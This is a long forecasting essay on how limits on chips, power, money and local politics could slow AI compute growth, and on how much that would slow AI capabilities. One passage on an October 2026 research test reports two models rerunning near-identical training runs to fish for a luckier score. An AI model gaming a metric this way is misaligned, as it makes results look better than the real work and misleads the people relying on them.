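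Developers have also restricted particular kinds of research. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, says the two companies had limited access to weaknesses their models had found. They did not announce a pause, although The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked for one.

None of this has measurably slowed AI. Biologists have voluntarily paused research before, though the pauses were narrow and temporary. In 1974 scientists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, and in 1976 US guidelines let most of that work proceed. In 2012 researchers who were making bird flu more transmissible agreed to stop for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. Both groups were small and had little money at stake, so AI developers would probably find it harder to agree.

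A pause in training would differ from a shortage of chips because chip deliveries and research on methods could continue. If they did so during a one-year pause, developers could resume with a much larger training run than the last one. Capability would then rise quickly and might recover much of the lost progress. A pause that also covered chip production would have a more lasting effect, and inspectors could monitor it more easily because so few factories make advanced chips.

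### Adoption

Institutions often take years to make use of a new technology. The economic historian Paul David described an example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. The largest gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around the motors.

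The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, a 2.6-fold increase. Over the same period, the longest time horizon METR measured rose about 25-fold.

AI adoption can't exceed 100% of businesses, so the range of dates for its inflection point is narrower than for quantities with no known ceiling. A logistic curve with that ceiling, fitted to the census figures, puts the inflection point in late 2029. If only 60% of businesses ever have a use for AI, it would come in mid-2028. The calculation uses two data points and has the usual weaknesses of logistic fits.

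The number of businesses using AI doesn't measure how heavily each one uses it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue has grown far faster than that number, partly because coding agents use so much compute. A few industries that use AI heavily could therefore fund further growth in compute while most of the economy changes slowly.

Liability and trust can hold back even systems that perform well. Waymo found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But California barred them from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Regulators may judge a machine by its unusual failures as well as its average performance, and a company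 that uses AI for medical or legal work has to consider who is liable when the AI makes a mistake. Retraining staff also takes time, particularly when their job changes from doing the work to checking it.

### Does competition defeat restraint?

A company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind those that don't. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warns that American limits are tightening while China mobilizes to catch up and Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Politicians feel the same pressure. After winning in Texas, Hinojosa told CNN that she didn't hate data centers, only the way they were "taking advantage of Texas".

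Other countries could not quickly make up for a halt in American data center construction. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. If new capacity is divided the same way, other countries would have to roughly quadruple their own additions to keep total capacity growing at the same pace.

Competition also influences local decisions less than national ones. A town that accepts a data center gets the noise and perhaps higher bills, while most of the benefit of leading in AI goes elsewhere. National governments don't always put competition first either, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed. Competition therefore makes a long, worldwide slowdown unlikely but does little to prevent local bans or sudden national interventions.

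### Forecasting political limits

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a large energy technology that met local opposition. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and canceled roughly half. They completed none of those they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Yet capacity doubled from about 50 GW in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, to about 100 GW in 1990, because utilities were still finishing older projects. A forecaster who watched only capacity would have noticed the collapse in new orders more than a decade late.

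Public opposition was only one reason reactor construction slowed. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates and long delays made reactors more expensive. France still built enough reactors to supply about three-quarters of its electricity. Policy could also reverse within months. Germany extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, then decided in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, to close them all.

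Because data centers take years to build, the opposition of 2026 should affect capacity around 2028 or 2029. Any effect should appear sooner in new projects, which have not declined. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that starts were still rising in the autumn. Morales reports that the Dodge Momentum Index, which tracks planned commercial and institutional building, rose nearly 26% in a year, mostly because of data centers.

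Recent counts make a poor base rate because they change so quickly. Local opposition led developers to cancel 2 projects in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). If that growth continued, developers would cancel almost 90 in 2026. Relae's third-quarter count grew only 2.3-fold from a year earlier, which would give fewer than 60. The first forecast depends on opposition continuing to spread as fast as it did when it was new.

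Knowing what a politician stands to gain can be more useful. Hinojosa predicted that Abbott would lift the Texas pause on November 4, right after the election, and Abbott's office sent the notice on November 13. Such forecasts need a probability and a clear test. In September, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) rated the likelihood of a pause within the next year or two as "very high" in New Hampshire and "medium-high" in Arizona. Those labels are hard to score, and they are of little use for estimating computing capacity, since New Hampshire has almost no data centers.

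Prediction markets require a probability and a test for whether the event happened. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if it does, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The payout depends heavily on the contract's wording. A contract on whether Texas would "pause data centers" in 2026 would have paid out, even though the permit freeze lasted only eight weeks. Prices can also mislead when few people trade.

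Conditional forecasts help by separating the chance that a rule is adopted from the effect it would have. The probabilities and effects below are made up, and 100 stands for the capacity the United States would add in 2029 without new limits.

| Scenario | Probability | Capacity added in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| No major new limits | 60% | 100 |
| Several large states pause for a year | 30% | 85 |
| National moratorium | 10% | 40 |

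The average is about 90, but none of the scenarios produces that figure. A planner needs to know that there will probably be no loss, but there is a one in ten chance of losing more than half. Separate scenarios also make the forecast easier to update. For example, if Congress ruled out a national moratorium, the average would rise to 95.

Conditional forecasts don't always show cause and effect. States are more likely to restrict data centers when developers are building many of them, so a prediction market might correctly forecast more capacity if there are many moratoria than if there are few. To estimate the effect of the moratoria, a forecaster would have to compare places with similar construction plans but different rules.

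## How much a compute slowdown would slow capabilities

If growth in training compute fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, AI might improve at about two-thirds of its present pace, or at less than a third. Forecasts differ most at this step because nobody knows whether algorithmic progress would continue without fast-growing compute. The table shows the pace after such a slowdown as a share of the present pace, measured in doublings of effective compute per year.

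| Algorithmic progress now | Pace if algorithmic progress continues unchanged | Pace if it slows in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 61% | 29% |
| 6x a year | 69% | 29% |
| 10x a year | 73% | 29% |

In the first row, growth in effective compute falls from 12-fold a year (3.6 doublings) to 4.5-fold (2.2 doublings) if algorithmic progress continues unchanged. Tripling the estimate of algorithmic progress changes the result far less than switching columns does.

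### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute developers needed to reach the same result in different years. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho found that the compute needed for a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months, or nearly threefold progress a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho published with other colleagues in December 2025, measures capability on many tests instead of loss and estimates about sixfold progress a year. Whitfill and colleagues inferred 3.5-fold from time horizons, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

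Developers have better data and may get higher estimates. Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold efficiency gains a year and guesses how companies calculate them. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company would report a 3.3-fold gain. But some new methods work best in large runs, so part of that gain came from the larger run. At 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods might match only what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The lower figure is a better guide to progress if training runs stop growing.

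### Anthropic's training runs

In December 2026, Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far that methods matter more than the size of training runs. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says this figure includes reinforcement learning.

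Outsiders' estimates had been much higher. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on that post, had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now thinks several of them used less than 10^26. Overestimating compute by a factor of three makes algorithmic progress look three times too small, because the product of the two has to match the same capability. Public estimates for other companies' models, including GPT-6 Astra, could contain similar errors.

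Reinforcement learning explains part of the gain. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists pretraining losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, so teaching a model to reason raised its score more than much better pretraining did.

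The disclosure is limited evidence about a slowdown. It covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOPs. It also covers only single training runs, and the company may have needed much of its fast-growing total compute to discover the methods that kept those runs small. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also describes it as an important foundation for research, but he expects AI that works on algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs grow little (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

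### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues make the best-known argument that capabilities would slow in proportion to compute. It has three steps.

First, a model's time horizon Y depends only on its effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier. The researchers argue that the relationship is a power law:

Y ∝ (A × C)^γ

Second, algorithmic progress comes from experiments. If E is the compute that a developer spends on them, then

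growth rate of A ∝ E^λ/A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E stopped growing, A would keep rising and its growth rate would shrink toward zero. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Third, training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, so C and E grow at the same rate. Putting the steps together,

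growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

All the terms before the last one are constants, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If γ is 0.454 and λ/β is 0.95, values the researchers use in an appendix, the time horizon doubles every 7 months with fourfold growth in compute and every 14 months with twofold growth.

The power law is the step the researchers could test, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same methods at every size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% when they corrected for Meta training every size of Llama on the same amount of text.

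One forecast applies the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth at OpenAI to the company's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. For 50% reliability, the delay is four years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling adds 7 months of delay. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% time horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add about 17 months to the delay.

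The delays depend heavily on the power law. Allowing for the slight flattening at the top of the data increased the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference. If staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### How the model fared in 2026

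Growth in time horizons has since sped up far more than the model allows. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold on the old trend. If the exponential growth rate of time horizons were proportional to that of compute, compute growth would have had to jump from fourfold to about 15-fold a year. New computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and even Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing only fourfold.

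One possible explanation is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post published after METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of training compute. Suppose its share rises from 1% to 40% over two years while total training compute quadruples each year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 25-fold a year, but it can't keep growing faster than the total for long after that. This explanation remains plausible, though no such slowdown had appeared by November.

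The other explanation is that AI now does part of the research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left this out by assuming that compute, not labor, limits algorithmic progress. They warned that their model would become inaccurate if that assumption failed.

The 2026 data therefore show that the ratio between the two growth rates isn't constant, but capabilities could still depend on compute. If the present ratio held and compute growth halved, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 7.2. However, the forecast delays for month-long tasks look much too long. A work month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away from 27 hours, which takes about nine months at the present pace. Reaching a work month at 80% reliability would take about a year and a half, assuming GPT-5's ratio between the two time horizons. Both dates fall before the slowdown OpenAI projected.

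### Whether labor can replace compute

AI research needs labor to think of ideas, write code and interpret results, and it needs compute to run experiments. Economists often describe such a combination with this formula:

R = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is labor (human or AI) and K is research compute, all measured relative to today. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the formula becomes L^0.55 × K^0.45, which Tadepalli uses.

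| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10x labor | Output with 1,000x labor | Labor needed to make up for half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3x | 1.3x | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.2x | 5.5x |
| 1 | 3.5x | 45x | 1.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 318x | 1.5x |

A million AI researchers could almost entirely make up for a shortage of chips if the elasticity is 1 or more, but if it is 0.5 or less, they would hardly double research output without more chips.

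Past data can't easily show which row is right. A 10% increase in labor raises output by 5.0% to 5.4%, depending on the row, and the rows differ much only when labor grows much faster than compute. Until recently, developers' compute grew several times faster than their staff.

Labor can also make compute more productive. A researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips, which has the same effect as increasing K. If AI made each experiment twice as informative, research could lose half its compute without slowing down, even in the top row.

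### AI doing AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's model improvement has sped up roughly twofold, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against Todd's suggestion, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a one-off jump in training compute might explain the strength of Anthropic's Mythos.

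METR's estimate from Anthropic's capability index is 1.9-fold, but other reasonable analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, explains the reasoning. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, each extra chip becomes more useful, so a sensible company also doubles its research compute. With exponents of 0.55 for researchers' work and 0.45 for compute, output then doubles, but 45% of the credit belongs to compute. The 80% that METR credited to AI therefore splits into 44% for AI and 36% for the extra compute that AI made worth buying. In this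 example, if Anthropic had been unable to get more chips, doubling researchers' productivity would have raised output only 1.46-fold.

Tadepalli's split assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much a company buys. Chips were scarce in 2026, so Anthropic may have added less compute than the formula recommends, in which case AI would deserve more of the credit than the split gives it. But the argument does weaken an apparently reassuring finding in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic expects to keep adding compute during that year, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if it couldn't.

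Two experiments from October 2026 tested research skills more directly, with very different results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

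Newer models that already knew of the paper did better but still fell short of its result, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. The test covers only one invention, and a developer's own agents may have better tools and more compute. Still, it shows that AI labor can waste compute when the research is open-ended.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose experiments well. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the advantage carried over to research at a leading developer, it could offset losing more than half of the developer's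 experimental compute. Eight tasks are too few to establish that it would, especially since Owen and Bye found that slightly older models showed poor judgment on a longer project.

### Could software progress sustain itself?

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI systems that do research, and these improve the software further. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which would slow this process.

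Davidson summarizes the contest in one number, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency/growth rate of research inputs

If research compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, combined input grows about 2.4-fold a year under Tadepalli's exponents. Threefold annual algorithmic progress then implies an r of 1.2, and sixfold implies 2.0.

Now suppose AI takes over all the research and the stock of chips stops growing. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles AI labor, which speeds up research by 2^0.55. The next doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. Its duration therefore changes by a factor of

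2^(1/r − 0.55)

Doublings get shorter if r is above 1.8. (The threshold is 1 if research needs no compute for experiments.) The last column assumes that the first doubling takes two months.

| Past algorithmic progress | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 1.2 | 19% longer | 50 months |
| 3.5x a year | 1.4 | 11% longer | 34 months |
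| 6x a year | 2.0 | 4% shorter | 17 months |
| 10x a year | 2.6 | 11% shorter | 13 months |

Current estimates of algorithmic progress fall on both sides of the threshold. Even if the true value is below it, progress could be extremely fast for a while, because full automation would provide a huge supply of labor from the start.

Supporters of the explosion argument can point out that the table counts only the number of AI researchers. Better software also makes each of them smarter and faster, which could push even the first row over the threshold. AI researchers could also save compute by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and catching bugs before a run starts. Davidson argues that methods that work best in large runs inflate r only slightly, because companies probably measure progress every few months and training runs grow little in that time.

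Skeptics can accept all of this and still expect experiments to hold research back. Elasticity matters more than r. If it is 0.5, output can rise at most 2.2-fold on a fixed stock of chips, unless AI also makes experiments more informative. A company may have to test a method at full scale before trusting it in an expensive model, and a two-month training run takes two months however many researchers are waiting for the result. One Anthropic employee quoted by Barlark described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

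The estimates of r could also be too high. Whitfill and colleagues cite a value of 0.95 for OpenAI, with labor accounting for two-thirds of research input. With those figures, each doubling would take 30% longer than the last. AI skills may also be uneven, since Newsroom America lists choosing a new research direction among the tasks that are hard to teach by reinforcement learning.

Forecasters may have underestimated the feedback so far. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. A year later, METR already thought that a doubling of the pace at one company was likely, though according to Mowshowitz its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is evidence of a feedback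 loop, but only weak evidence about whether the loop would survive without more compute, because Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly throughout.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, built a model in 2025 that combines these arguments and represents progress as a loop. Training compute and software together determine what AI can do. AI then adds to coding labor, which combines with compute to produce experiments. AI also gradually improves the choice of experiments, which the group calls research taste. The experiments improve the software, with diminishing returns, and the loop starts again. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers has published a simplified version.

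An early milestone in the model is an automated coder, a system that can replace a developer's whole coding staff. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon such a system would need and then extrapolate. The table below shows a simplified version of this calculation. It starts from an 80% time horizon of about 5 hours in November 2026, which is METR's 27 hours divided by GPT-5's ratio of 5.5, and counts a work year as 2,000 hours. The last column assumes that a compute slowdown lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months in January 2029.

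| Time horizon needed (80% reliability) | Date on the present trend | Date with a slowdown from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 work year | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 |
| 10 work years | Mid-2030 | End of 2031 |
| 100 work years | Mid-2031 | End of 2033 |

The required time horizon is largely a matter of judgment, and it changes the date as much as the slowdown does. If the requirement is one work year, a slowdown that starts in 2029 comes too late to delay the date much. If it is 100 work years, the same slowdown delays the date by two and a half years.

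This calculation ignores the possibility that AI labor could make up for some of the missing compute. Suppose again that growth in compute falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, with Tadepalli's exponents and an r of 1.4. If effective research labor keeps growing only 1.6-fold a year, as human staff did at OpenAI, effective compute eventually grows at 39% of its old pace. If AI raises labor growth to fourfold a year, the figure is 66%, and at tenfold it is 93%.

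Effective labor at the leading developers is probably growing faster than 1.6-fold a year, given how much of Anthropic's acceleration METR attributes to AI, but tenfold looks too high while models still fail at open-ended research. A severe compute slowdown would therefore most likely cut progress to between 40% and two-thirds of its present pace. The drop would be larger if labor and compute are harder to substitute than these exponents imply, and it could disappear if AI can do the whole research job before compute growth slows.

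## Combining the constraints and spotting a real slowdown

Growth in AI compute slows when any one limit binds, so a combined forecast is earlier than most of the separate estimates for each limit. Suppose power, chips and money each have a 50% chance of binding by 2030. If the three are independent, the chance that none binds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one binds is 87.5%. If they always bind together, the chance that at least one binds is 50%.

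For independent limits with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the general formula is

chance that at least one binds = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Real limits are partly related, so the table shows results for different correlations between the three dates. Each date is drawn from a bell curve with a median of 2030.

| Correlation between each pair of dates | Chance that at least one limit binds by 2030 |
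|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 1 | 50% |

If three independent limits each have a median date of mid-2030 and an 80% interval from the end of 2027 to the start of 2033, the median date for the first of them to take hold is late 2028. Averaging the three medians would give a date more than a year and a half too late.

### Shared and opposite causes

Investor sentiment is the most important shared cause, because the same investors pay for chips, buildings and power plants. Epoch AI's 2024 study included a link of this kind, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data center power. It also assumed a correlation of −0.7 between the length of training runs and the improvement in chip efficiency, because developers have more reason to train for longer when chips improve slowly.

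The correlation between run length and growth in power in that study looks wrong. Epoch AI lists it as +0.5, but its reasoning that developers will train for longer if power is scarce implies a negative value. With a positive value, long runs tend to coincide with plentiful power, which makes the range of possible training run sizes too wide.

Other causes bring some limits closer and delay others. Scarcity raises prices, which draws in new supply and drives some buyers away. A limit that binds early also postpones the others. In the first example for the crossing-time formula, the limit was 3.3 years away, but it would be 5.2 years away if a chip shortage cut growth in demand from threefold to twofold after two years.

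A loss of investor confidence would slow the supply of chips and power together, but it would cut demand even faster, so there might never be a shortage of either. Growth could therefore slow without reaching a physical limit, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of a slowdown from any cause.

### A simple simulation

A spreadsheet can model these interactions. It starts with the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 set to 1, then each year adds the smallest of the amounts that chips, power and money allow. In the run below, the chip limit grows 2.5-fold a year and the money limit 2.3-fold. AI's power capacity starts at 30 gigawatts and grows by 35, 60, 80, 90 and 90 gigawatts in successive years, while each gigawatt supports 40% more computing every year. These inputs are illustrative, though close to recent trends.

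| Year | Chips allow | Power allows | Money allows | Capacity added | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 2.5x |
| 2029 | 26 | 21 | 24 | 21 | 2.2x |
| 2030 | 65 | 31 | 56 | 31 | 1.8x |

Power replaces chips as the binding constraint in 2029, and growth slows. But additions still rise every year, so there is no inflection point. If investors cut the money available in 2030 by 70%, the remaining money would pay for additions of only about 17, and the inflection point would come after 2029.

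We can turn this into a forecast by replacing each fixed growth rate with a random draw from a plausible range. Each run also draws one number for investor sentiment, which raises or lowers all three limits. When a limit has been binding for a year, its supply grows faster after the appropriate lead time. After several thousand runs, we count how often additions have fallen by each date and which limit was binding. Running the model again without the shared sentiment factor shows how much the forecast depends on it.

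### How past forecasts have done

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chip manufacturing second. Most of the shortages since then have been in the chip supply chain, first in packaging, then memory, then 3 nm wafers. Chiam and colleagues list data center power among the earlier constraints, but by March 2026 they considered silicon the main one.

The study was about the largest training run possible in 2030, so this doesn't refute it. But its limit on chip production has held up poorly. The model capped production at TSMC's projected output of all wafers more advanced than 7 nm, and the cap made no significant difference by 2030. Because the cap combined several processes, it didn't reflect the 2026 wafer shortage caused by AI chips all moving to the 3 nm process at once.

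In April 2025, Epoch AI again expected companies to get the chips and capital they needed but thought they might run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. The forecast about chips has held up poorly so far, and it is too early to judge the one about power. The largest site now has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's figures, and the largest one under construction should have 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The power of the largest site would then have to almost double each year to reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030.

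Both forecasts were more accurate about the overall pace of growth than about which input would run short first. Two forecasts from one organization are a small sample, but they are a reason to put more weight on the combined probability than on the ranking.

### Nesov's forecast of a slowdown after 2027 to 2029

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (spring 2025) is more specific because it depends on a single limit, the cost of the largest training system.

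| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | On trend | $140 billion |
| 2030 | On trend | $770 billion |

The computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Cheaper computing contributed roughly 1.4-fold a year, and bigger budgets contributed the rest. Nesov considers spending $140 billion borderline plausible, but thinks nobody will spend $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov projects for 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

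One commenter on the post objected that chip production would keep growing about 1.3-fold a year and chips would improve 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold growth instead of 1.4-fold. Another pointed out that chip designers' large profit margins could shrink. Nesov replied that removing those margins would cut the cost of a system by 60% at most and shorten the 22 years by less than three. Later price data from Epoch AI fit that estimate. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A complete switch to the TPU would equal 2.7 years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

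So far, compute is somewhat below Nesov's projection and spending is above it. Nesov expected the 2026 system to match about 1.1 million H100s. The largest site has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost more than Nesov expected. Nesov also thought the 2026 system could train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the highest estimate for any model released by November. But industry capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, so a $140 billion system in 2028 looks more affordable than it did in 2025.

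The slowdown is untested because it was never due before 2027. There is good reason to expect some slowdown, since budgets can't keep growing at this pace for long. But a drop to 1.4-fold requires budgets to stop growing completely. Epoch AI expects less than that, with the leading developers slowing to the growth rate of the world's compute. Progress in capabilities may also take time to slow. The commenter who expected margins to shrink thought that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

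### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were producing smaller gains than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released the model at the center of the reports as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing.

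The reports had some basis, but the scaling laws predicted only a modest gain. Nesov's estimates imply that GPT-4.5 used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. With the illustrative scaling-law exponent of 0.1, that increase removes only about a quarter of the error above the floor.

The mistake was to treat pretraining as the whole of AI progress. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin points out that OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen two to three times as fast as before. Pretraining itself then sped up in 2026.

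The same mood returned in October 2025. Wiblin says GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend, but the public saw it as a flop. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, after better coding agents came out, he called them a "powerful alien tool". Expert impressions can evidently reverse faster than any trend in the data. Most of these claims also lacked a measure, threshold or date, so nobody can score them properly.

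### Signs to watch

Computing capacity grows more slowly when buyers lose interest or when factories can't keep up with demand, but prices fall in the first case and rise in the second. If prices fall while capacity grows rapidly, supply is catching up with demand, which isn't a sign of a slowdown.

| Sign | If demand is falling | If supply is short | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Fall faster than usual | Hold steady or rise | Within weeks, but noisy |
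| HBM contract prices | New contracts are cheaper | New contracts are dearer | About once a year |
| Backlogs of equipment orders | Shrink because orders fall | Grow although factories are busy | One to five years ahead |
| Canceled projects | Developers lack tenants or funding | Developers lack power, chips or permits | Two to three years ahead |
| New capacity per quarter | Slows while rents fall | Slows while rents rise | A few months late |

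Each sign needs a baseline. Wiblin says the cost of renting a given amount of compute has fallen about 30% a year, or 3% a month, over the past decade, so even a steady rent for an old chip points to a shortage. Chiam and colleagues say the next generation of HBM could need nearly four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, up from three times, so HBM prices could rise even if the shortage doesn't get worse. A backlog can shrink because factories are delivering faster, or grow because nervous buyers order the same turbine twice. Cancellations mean little unless they are compared with the number of new projects.

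To see whether a slowdown in chips is slowing AI progress, a forecaster can divide the rise in a capability index by the number of times training compute doubled over the same period. If compute growth slows and this ratio rises, better methods are making up the difference. If compute grows as before and the ratio falls, new methods are adding less than they used to. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, so the forecaster needs data on several models from more than one developer.

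### What falling rents meant in November 2026

Falling chip rents in November may have been a warning of a slowdown. SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to 35%, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

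The size of the fall depends on the starting date. An H200 rented for $6.53 an hour in late November, 16% below its November 11 peak, according to the price index company Ornn (cited in SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*). But that was still 43% more than 11 weeks earlier, in early September, when Ornn's price was $4.56 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

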